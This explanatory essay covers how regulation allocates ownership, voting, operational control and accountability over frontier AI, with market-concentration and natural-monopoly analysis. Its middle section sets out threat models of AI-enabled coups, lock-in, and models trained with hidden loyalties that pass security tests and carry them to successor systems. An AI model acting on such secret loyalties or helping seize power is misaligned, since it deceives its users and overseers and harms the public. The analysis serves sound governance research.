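# How regulation shapes who owns and controls advanced AI

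## What it means to own, control and answer for an AI system

Regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the statutes, licences, court rulings and public contracts that bind the companies building the most capable systems. Public argument about these rules is mostly about safety, but the rules also affect who may enter the business, who holds shares and votes in existing companies, who can stop the release of a new system, and who pays when a system does harm. A person can hold any one of these positions without the others, and much confusion comes from assuming they go together.

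*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. Because the frontier moves, legislators need a measurable way to define it, and California's chose computing power. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That count includes later changes such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), as the law firm Orrick explained in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A fixed threshold will miss some of what matters, and the legislators acknowledged in the act's findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks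 later and call for more legislation.

Training produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model if they also have enough *compute*, the computing power needed to train and use AI models. Weights differ from compute as property because a thief can copy them without removing the original, while compute depends on data centres, which can't be copied.

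### The layers of the industry

Companies can hold power over AI at four main layers. Nvidia and others design the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes many of them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to train models, and many other businesses build applications on these models.

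Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared concentration across layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Usage of frontier models scored near 1,150 and cloud platforms 1,410. Scores were much higher further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, a late step in assembling AI chips, scored 8,100 because one firm does about ninety per cent of it. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of the circuits, scored the maximum of 10,000.

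The cloud figure is compatible with the claim, made for instance by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, that three firms dominate that market. Three firms with shares of 28, 20 and 13 per cent hold 61 per cent of the market but add only 1,353 points to the index. At the model layer, usage is only one measure of concentration. A developer may have a dozen rivals for customers but far fewer that could afford its next training run.

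Owning hardware is also different from using it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI was probably the largest user among developers then, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest, Anthropic partly from SpaceX, which develops competing models.

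*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to chart links among some 9,700 organisations. The researchers stress that one company often has several roles: a cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications. Investment can also be circular, with one company investing in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. A company's position at one layer is therefore a poor guide to its power over the others.

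### Ownership without control

Shareholders in large companies lost control of them long before AI. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, pointed out that the ordinary idea of an owner combines interests in an enterprise with powers over it. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interests while a guardian has the powers. Means proposed a practical test: whoever has the actual power to select the board of directors, or a majority of it, controls the company.

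A person or firm can control a company while owning little or none of its stock. When the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued new shares in 1925, four-fifths of its common stock carried no vote for directors, so the bank Dillon Read could control a $130 million company with voting shares worth less than $2.25 million. The Van Sweringen brothers used a chain of holding companies, each controlling the next, to run eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets on an investment of under $20 million. In a voting trust, trustees vote other people's shares and don't need to own any themselves.

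Means then classified the 200 largest American corporations outside finance as they stood at the end of 1929. In 44 per cent of them, holding 58 per cent of the group's wealth, shareholders were so scattered that the managers in effect chose their own successors. In only 11 per cent did a person or small group own half or more of the stock. Means had reasonably reliable information for about two-thirds of the companies and called many of the percentages careful guesses. But the gap is too wide to be explained by misclassification.

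With the lawyer Adolf Berle, Means turned the study into a book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Tsuk (2005) finds it surprising that corporate lawyers remember the book for the split between ownership and control when it also called attention to the power of corporations over everyone else. The two concerns are linked in AI, because if a frontier company becomes very powerful, who picks its directors matters to people other than its investors.

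For AI companies it helps to cut "ownership" into four pieces:

- *Economic ownership* is the right to a share of the company's profits, and of its value if someone buys it.
- *Voting control* is the power to decide shareholder votes, which normally brings the choice of directors with it.
- The *right to appoint directors* can nonetheless sit elsewhere, because a charter may give it to a body with no ordinary financial stake, as Anthropic's does with a trust.
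- *Operational control* is the practical ability to train, change, release or shut down a model.

A company other than the developer can hold part of the operational control over an AI system. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in its own products, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that in such arrangements the developer may be unable to move the compute to its own research.

### Whatever the contract leaves open

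Economists later used "ownership" in almost the opposite sense to Means. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, virtually define it as the power to exercise control. They start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. If a publisher hires a printer to print a set number of copies of a book, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. The rights a contract spells out are *specific rights*. The right to decide everything else is the *residual control right*, and for Grossman and Hart, owning an asset means holding that right.

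Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea of ownership to the power to exclude other people from an asset. They explicitly separated this power from a claim on the asset's profits, which often goes with control but need not. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, wants and values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon and can expect a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the chef would spend, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. Changing only who can exclude others from the yacht therefore changes whether the chef acquires the skill.

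A developer that tailors its models to one cloud company's chips becomes dependent on that company. Its lease may fix price and capacity for years but have no clause for a government order to cut off a customer, or for a shortage in which the cloud company's own AI team wants the same machines. In those cases, the cloud company starts with the stronger bargaining position. The holder of a model's weights, by contrast, can exclude others from using them only while the file stays secret, so a company that publishes its weights gives up that ability for good.

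The theory has a limit that matters for any plan to buy or seize an AI company. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that buys the coal mine next door to stop the mine's owner from holding it to ransom. The purchase achieves little if only the current manager can run the mine, because the manager can demand a huge raise instead. Similarly, a government that acquired a frontier developer and lost its researchers would have the weights and the leases but might be unable to produce the next model.

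### Accountability

Having control means being able to give orders, but not necessarily having to explain them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, dismissal, a veto or a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose these consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it.

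Under this definition, a developer that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a specific body can question the report and act on the answers. Accountability is also narrower than control, since a boss can direct people through orders or bonuses without anyone having to justify their actions.

Bovens, writing about European public institutions, described two problems that carry over easily to AI. The first is "many hands", where outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a bad result. If a bank's chatbot gives ruinous advice, the fault might lie with the bank, the firm that adapted the model or the developer that trained it. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments like this when many organisations produce a system together. The second is "many eyes", where an actor faces several forums that judge it by different standards.

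### What "concentrated" can mean

People who argue about whether AI is concentrated are often measuring different things. The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates the development of leading models, the provision of AI services, and control over what the systems actually do. Any one of these can occur alone:

- One company trains every leading model but licenses the weights to hundreds of hosts, whose customers adapt them as they please. Only development is concentrated.
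- Dozens of laboratories train good models, and two cloud companies run nearly all of them, on terms that leave the choice of tasks to customers. Only provision is concentrated.
- Developers and hosts are both numerous, but a statute obliges every developer to train its models to obey one ministry. Here a single office sets the goals of systems it neither built nor runs.

One reader of the essay objected that the three form a chain of dependency, since whoever has the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and probably would during a period of rapid AI progress. The author replied that Amazon could in principle interfere with every server it rents out but does not because it depends on its customers' money, and that contracts and law could protect users of AI much as they protect people with bank accounts.

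Both views are partly right, and residual control rights show where they differ. Customers hold the rights specified in their contracts, and the host holds most of the rest. Control over AI therefore stays dispersed as long as the law and the host's need for revenue outweigh what the host could gain by taking control back. The need for revenue would restrain a company much less if it could earn more by using its best models itself than by selling access to them. Choosing a model's tasks is also different from setting its goals. Millions of users may each give a model different work, but its developer alone has decided, in training, what it will refuse and whose instructions it puts first.

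### An invented company

Suppose a frontier developer has 1,000 shares. A public fund holds 500 non-voting shares. The founder holds 150 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 350 with one vote each. The charter lets a trust, which owns no shares, appoint four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. A regulator can halt any release.

| | Share of profits | Shareholder votes | Directors chosen |
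|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 50% | none | none |
| Founder | 15% | 81% | 3 |
| Other investors | 35% | 19% | none |
| Trust | none | none | 4 |
| Regulator | none | none | none |

The public is the largest owner in the economic sense, entitled to half of what the company pays out. But the board decides whether to pay out profits or spend them on another data centre, and the fund cannot vote against the board. Hart says investors ask for votes partly because they worry that managers will reinvest profits instead of paying dividends.

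The trust controls the company by Means's test, since it picks most of the board. Whether it keeps that control depends on how the charter can be amended. If a simple majority of votes is enough, the founder can abolish the trust's right at any time. If an amendment needs the trust's consent, 81 per cent of the votes gives the founder much less control than it appears to. Day-to-day operational control lies with the executives and engineers who can access the weights and, if the company rents its data centres, partly with the landlord.

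The regulator can stop a company from releasing a model, but it cannot order a release, choose what the model learns to do, or prevent the company from using an unreleased model internally.

The company must justify its releases to the regulator, which may refuse them. The four directors appointed by the trust answer to it, provided it can also remove them. The arrangement does not make the trustees or the founder answer to anyone. The public's shares do not give it a forum of its own for demanding answers, so it relies on the regulator and whoever appoints the regulator.

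### How law assigns these rights

Governments can change these rights in several ways, each of which affects different rights. *Permission*, or licensing, forbids an activity until an official approves it, which gives the official some operational control and also determines who can enter the industry. *Prohibition*, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, stops everyone from doing the activity but doesn't change who holds shares and votes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes both among the proposals it collects, as licensing regimes and as temporary or permanent pauses.

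Company law on *corporate form* shapes control from inside the company by determining which classes of share may exist, who may appoint directors, and whether those directors must consider anything besides profit. *Taxation paid in shares* would give the state economic ownership, but voting rights only if the statute attached them. Through *compulsion*, a government can order a company to supply a service, or can take over the company itself. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this, since an owner keeps only the rights that the government or someone else has not taken by force.

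*Competition rules* change how many parties hold an asset, by blocking a merger, forcing a sale or requiring a company to deal with its rivals. They work best where a national authority has jurisdiction over the firms. The most concentrated layers of the AI industry are mostly in foreign or state hands, and Akimitsu concludes that governments can contest those only by imposing export controls and building capacity at home.

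## Why concentrated control of AI could be catastrophic

An unaccountable founder who holds most of a company's votes is usually a problem only for the other investors. With frontier AI, the worry is that such a founder, or a head of government with similar freedom, might gain power over the wider public. *Power concentration* means that a few people gain economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. It differs from market concentration, since a company such as ASML can have a monopoly on lithography machines without gaining military power.

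How bad concentrated control of AI would be depends partly on whether people could undo it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. One of their examples is a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

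The argument that concentrated control could lead to either outcome has four steps:

1. Rulers and executives have always needed many people's cooperation.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work.
3. A few people could command the AI.
4. Courts, elections, regulators and rivals may act too late to stop them.

All four are necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

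### The cooperation that rulers need

David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), was surprised at how easily the few govern the many. The governed are always stronger, he reasoned, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free governments, since even a Roman emperor who ruled his subjects by force had to persuade his guards to carry out his orders.

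Modern rulers need their armed forces but also fear them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik's explanation of this problem. Some rulers respond by counterbalancing, or dividing coercive power among several forces so that no commander can easily seize the state. Rulers' dependence on other people also benefits ordinary citizens, because workers can strike, officials can resign or leak information, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

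People comply with rulers far more often than they refuse. Dictators have usually found enough helpers, and Hume himself was puzzled by how readily people submit. But refusal has mattered at decisive moments. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler who expects refusal may also never give the order. The possibility of refusal is an unreliable check, but losing it would still remove a limit on what a ruler can attempt.

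### Replacing the people who could refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, in the extreme case in a single country, company or person. Automated soldiers and officials would not need to be persuaded to follow orders.

Sceptics doubt that this could happen quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but somebody has to build the factory, and a country that replaces its infantry with robots will do so over years and in public view.

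This is a good reason to doubt sudden takeovers by robot armies, but a weaker reason to doubt the premise, because a plotter doesn't have to replace everyone. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Much of the work in which refusal matters is also office work, such as drafting orders, moving money, watching communications, and checking what a new model was trained to do. Software can take over those jobs without anyone having to manufacture robots.

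A different objection is that rulers who use AI would still depend on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI raises the state's capacity but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. For example, a government whose police rely on rented data centres needs the owners' cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it. Both points suggest that a ruler who relies on AI would be less secure than the basic argument implies. But they don't restore the public's check on the ruler, because the people still able to refuse to cooperate might number a few hundred engineers and executives, where hundreds of thousands of people once could.

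### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI would let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

The most visible route is to replace human staff with AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. The leader can do this without hiding whom the systems obey. It removes the officers and civil servants who would have refused an illegal order. This route suits a head of state, who already has lawful authority over the army and the bureaucracy and can present the change as modernisation. A company head can replace staff only inside the company, which removes potential whistleblowers but doesn't provide military force.

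A company head could use hidden loyalties more easily than a head of state, who would need accomplices inside the developer. Someone who controls training could build a model that appears to serve its customers but secretly serves its maker. In the paper's example, military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces deploy them. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to them, with few humans in a position to notice.

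The last route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A small group of senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves AI that far exceeds human ability in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computer systems, and use it to gather power until a coup is feasible. This depends on the AI available to the group being far more capable than what everyone else can use, so it becomes harder when a rival has a comparable model.

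Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures protect against different people. Using several suppliers limits the damage a company head could do by making the company's models secretly loyal to them, but it is little help against a head of state who can give orders to every supplier. Protecting against a head of state requires models that refuse unlawful commands, and someone else has to control the rules those models follow.

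Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, so the evidence for all this is historical analogy and reasoning about scenarios. A plotter would also face a technical obstacle, because they need AI that reliably does what they want, and developers can't yet guarantee that for anyone. But this obstacle would shrink as safety research succeeds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a trade-off in which AI that follows its operators' wishes is less likely to take over by itself but more useful to operators with bad intentions.

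AI could also concentrate power gradually, without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies now erode more often because elected executives gradually expand their powers than because of classic coups. If a leader automates the tax office, then the police, then the election authority, there may be no single day on which anyone can say a coup occurred. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers an unintentional version, in which a government comes to rely on advanced AI for critical strategic operations and power passes to whoever runs the AI.

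### Checks that come too late, and lock-in

A developer can use a model internally before releasing it. Governments know little about what such models can do or what companies use them for. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, this gives plotters both secrecy and speed. A hidden loyalty would enter a model during training, but a mapping of AI governance cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) found that regulators concentrate on the late stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring.

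Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the past is a poor guide to whether concentrated power can be corrected later, because the causes of political change may themselves disappear. In the past, courts have annulled emergency decrees, voters have removed aspiring autocrats, and every empire so far has ended. Leaders' control has also been limited because they die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their purposes. Advanced AI could remove each of these limits.

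The essay describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI system to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then put military and police systems under that AI's supervision. It would store copies of the AI's weights in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. The essay compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

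*Lock-in* is the usual name for such an outcome, though it doesn't require that society stop changing. The essay uses a definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before and much less uncertain afterwards. The essay favors the term "path-dependence", partly because "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, when the people in charge may be able to change course but never want to.

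Two requirements make permanent rule harder to achieve: the rulers would need AI whose goals they could set and verify, and they would need protection from outsiders, through either worldwide dominance or defences strong enough to keep rivals out. A leading country or company might work towards dominance by turning a temporary advantage into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up minerals, chip materials and sites for power generation before others saw their importance. *Persistent Path-Dependence* does not confidently predict any of this. Still, if a mistake might be permanent, even a modest probability of it makes early checks valuable.

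### The dangers of many developers

Having more developers is the natural remedy for concentrated control, but each one is another organisation that might release something dangerous, have its model weights stolen or sell its services to a terrorist. Competition also gives each developer a reason to hurry. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that racing can lead developers to neglect safety and makes it harder to pause at a critical time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.) Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat by the rival, in war, or in both sides losing control of the AI.

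Racing also makes seizures of power more likely, because hurried developers have less time to check their models for hidden loyalties. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that reducing race dynamics should help with every kind of risk, including misuse by people and takeover by AI.

It doesn't follow that there should be a single developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours an allied project led by the United States, concedes that going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" would concentrate power further. Forethought adds that merging might reduce racing less than it seems, because teams within one project can race each other, China might speed up in response, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failings, and some will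 compete to look safer. A single project would leave fewer security systems to defend against theft but would attract more serious attacks. Forethought concludes that the effect of merging is "very unclear", but tentatively prefers several projects because of the risk of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson wrote both the Forethought note and *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent.

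A broader survey found experts similarly worried about power centralisation and competitive dynamics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over five years and could revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous reasons. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was 18.0 per cent for power centralisation and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 11 and 7 per cent.

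These numbers are experts' beliefs, and the threshold for "catastrophic", such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was lower than Grey and Segerie's. The power centralisation category also included the unfair distribution of benefits, so 18 per cent is not the estimated chance of a coup. The change between the two scenarios is more informative, although experts may have imagined different safeguards. They expected ordinary policy to do more about racing than about concentration. One participant's explanation was that the organisations building AI are often those best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentration hard to reverse.

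### A calculation with four developers

Suppose that each of four independent developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The probability that all four avoid disaster is 0.98⁴, or about 0.922, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8 per cent.

A sole developer of equal competence has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster by accident, and some further chance, *a*, of abusing its position. One developer is as dangerous as four when 0.98 × (1 − *a*) equals 0.98⁴, which makes *a* about 5.9 per cent. Four developers are safer than one only if the chance of abuse is higher than that.

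This treats an accident and an abuse of power as equally bad. If abuse is three times as bad, perhaps because it would be harder to reverse, the break-even point drops to about 2 per cent. The assumptions about the four developers matter just as much. In the table, the sole developer's risk of accident stays at 2 per cent.

| Assumption about the four developers | Chance of at least one disaster | Break-even chance of abuse by a sole developer |
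|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Half of each 2% risk comes from one shared flaw | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| The whole 2% risk comes from one shared flaw | 2.0% | 0% |
| Racing doubles each risk to 4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Competition on safety halves each risk to 1% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Shared flaws are plausible because developers use similar training methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers. If all four models would fail in the same way, having four makes an accident no more likely than having one, and the case for a single developer disappears. Racing greatly strengthens that case, because it raises each developer's risk of an accident. But a sole domestic developer may still be racing a foreign one, which would raise its risk too.

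The calculation also assumes that none of the four would seize power. Rivals make that harder, since they can expose a plot and their models can help others resist it. But any of the four could try, and one might pull far ahead. If each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding despite the other three, the break-even point in the first row would rise from 5.9 to 9.6 per cent. Nobody knows the true values, so the calculation cannot settle how many developers there should be. It does show that the risk depends less on their number than on how hard they race, how alike their mistakes are, and whether they can restrain one another.

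### Four tests for an ownership regime

Laws can change all of these things, so it makes sense to judge an ownership regime by how it affects them rather than by whether the owner is public or private.

One test of a regulatory regime is whether it reduces racing among AI developers. Saeri and colleagues explain that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while the benefits go to society at large. A regime passes this test if a developer loses less by slowing down than it did before. A duty that binds every competitor can achieve this, but one that binds only the most careful company may let a less careful one take the lead.

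One way to judge whether a regime prevents a seizure of power is to count the people whose refusal would stop an unlawful order, then ask whether any one person could dismiss or bypass them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* proposes a stricter test for computer systems, under which dividing control is useful only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. Under this test, three oversight boards appointed by the same minister would count as one.

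Sharing the gains from AI means sharing access to it as well as money. Forethought argues that competition pushes companies to offer better services to more people at lower prices, and that a single project would lack this incentive. A public dividend might compensate for higher prices, but people who depend on it also need a way to stop the government or company that pays it from cutting it off. This protection matters more if AI replaces most human work, because people could then no longer defend their income by going on strike.

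People can correct a mistake only if someone outside the organisation can discover it, has the legal right to reverse it, and can act before the change becomes permanent. Regimes differ greatly in how easy their mistakes are to correct. A regulator can lift an unnecessary ban next year, but nobody can recall published model weights, and a government that has merged four laboratories into one can't easily recreate the rivals it abolished.

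## Why few companies build the most capable models

Judging a law's effect on concentration requires knowing how concentrated frontier AI would be without it. Nobody can observe that directly, because governments already intervene in the industry. US export controls, for example, limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. But the costs of building and running models, along with 2026 market shares, allow a reasonable guess.

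### Training once, serving millions

A developer spends most of the money for a model before the first customer uses it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list compute, data and skilled staff as the main expenses of training. These are *fixed costs*, which stay the same however many questions the model answers. Each answer adds a small computing cost. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, cost over $100 million to train.

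Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, took these figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue over the same six months was $16.28 billion. It spent about four times as much on developing future models as on serving customers, and the cost of that development does not depend on how many customers it has.

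Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and the cost of serving it rises in proportion to use. Two developers would spend $20 billion on training instead of $10 billion, and the total cost of serving would be the same. One developer could therefore supply a market of any size more cheaply than two.

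Limited capacity can change this. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a ping-pong-ball factory already operating at full capacity. If people want more balls, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. AI developers are short of capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. But the analogy is imperfect because the first developer can run a copy of its existing model in the next data centre, while a newcomer has to train a model first.

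### How many firms can recover their costs

A natural monopoly in this sense can still end up with several firms if prices stay far enough above the cost of serving customers. The standard way to work out how many is to use a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot devised in 1838. In it, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and sells at the price that clears the market.

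Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is total output. Each unit costs c to produce, and each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter. A firm that produces q earns (a − bQ − c)q − F. It does best where a small change in q no longer raises its profit, which happens when a − c − bQ − bq = 0. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so:

- each firm produces q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1));
- the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c) / (n + 1);
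- profit per firm is M/(n + 1)² − F, where M = (a − c)²/b.

M measures the size of the market and equals four times what a monopolist (n = 1) would earn before paying F. It is not the market's revenue. Firms keep entering until one more would make a loss, so the market supports the largest whole number of firms, n, for which M/(n + 1)² is at least F.

If M is $400 billion and the fixed cost F is $10 billion, five firms each earn $400 billion/36, or $11.1 billion, which leaves $1.1 billion after the fixed cost. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the AI market. With a sixth firm, each would earn only $8.2 billion and lose $1.8 billion after the fixed cost, so the sixth stays out. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and four would score 2,500.

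| Fixed cost F | Firms that survive | Profit per firm | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | 7 | $1.3bn | 1,429 |
| $10bn | 5 | $1.1bn | 2,000 |
| $20bn | 3 | $5.0bn | 3,333 |
| $40bn | 2 | $4.4bn | 5,000 |
| $90bn | 1 | $10.0bn | 10,000 |

Anything that raises F, including the cost of complying with a rule, reduces the number of firms the market can support, and growth in M increases it. If F and M both grow tenfold, that number stays the same.

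The five firms together spend $50 billion on training, while a monopolist would spend $10 billion. This duplication uses up nearly all of the benefit from lower prices, so buyers' gains and firms' profits add up to about $144 billion with five firms and $140 billion with one. But buyers are far better off with five firms, gaining $139 billion instead of $50 billion.

All this assumes identical products, equal costs, straight-line demand, no collusion, and firms that enter once, choose their output at the same time and never accept a loss. If firms with spare capacity competed on price instead, they would undercut one another until the price equalled the cost of serving. No firm would recover F, so only one could last. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the leading developers were close to that kind of price war, since many observers believed their prices barely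 covered the cost of running the models. Scarce compute makes Cournot's version more plausible, because developers have to book capacity years ahead and can't quickly serve a rival's customers.

Differences between products make room for more firms. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that every major model launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, with little sign of one model taking users from another. This is weak evidence about causes, because almost any launch in a fast-growing market will coincide with growth. Still, a business that pays for both Claude and ChatGPT is treating them as different products.

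### The argument over natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, partly because fixed costs are high. With minor changes, one general model can plan a holiday or check computer code, so it is cheaper than a separate model for each industry. Chips are scarce, large technology companies hold much of the best private data, and a newcomer has to hire researchers away from the leaders. Developers had also stopped publishing how their best models worked. But Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

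Korinek and Vipra softened this view a year later. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and monopoly as a future risk. They noted that digital platforms had gone through years of losses before most competitors gave up, and that AI companies might do the same. They also described an "intelligence feedback loop," in which a developer whose internal models are better at programming and research can build the next model sooner, so its lead might keep growing.

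Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, now or probably later. They make four main claims:

- Followers can catch up cheaply. Each further gain in ability takes many times more compute, so a model slightly behind the best costs far less to train. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level about every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later.
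- Having more users no longer makes a model much better. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and progress depends on how well engineers design the exercises.
- Customers have varied tastes, so no single product suits everyone.
- Training is cheap relative to the market. They compare perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 with about $5 billion to serve OpenAI's users and over $10 billion in revenue.

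Some cite OpenAI's falling prices as evidence of competition. The company charged $10 per million input tokens for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August.

The two sides largely agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra add that habit keeps customers with the product they know. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again if models learn practical trades by guiding people through real jobs.

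Anthropic now spends four times as much on development as on serving customers, whereas Goldstein and Salib supposed that training cost less than serving. Part of the difference is that they counted a single training run, while a developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for failed experiments and the next model. The same problem affects their best example of a cheap follower, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the work without redoing the research, which is true of V3 but doesn't help a company trying to build something new.

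Their claim about followers has held up better. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best model with open weights (weights that anyone may download and run) scored as well on Epoch's tests of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Followers this close make it hard to charge monopoly prices for last year's abilities. They offer less protection against a group that wants to misuse this year's abilities, since a lead of half a year might be long enough to break into critical systems.

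Much therefore depends on whether having a lead helps a developer pull further ahead. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That shows how heavily a leading developer relies on its own tools, but not how much they speed up its research. If a lead does help a developer extend it, followers will fall further behind and Korinek and Vipra's worry will be more justified. But if methods keep spreading as fast as they have, Goldstein and Salib are right that a monopoly is unlikely to last.

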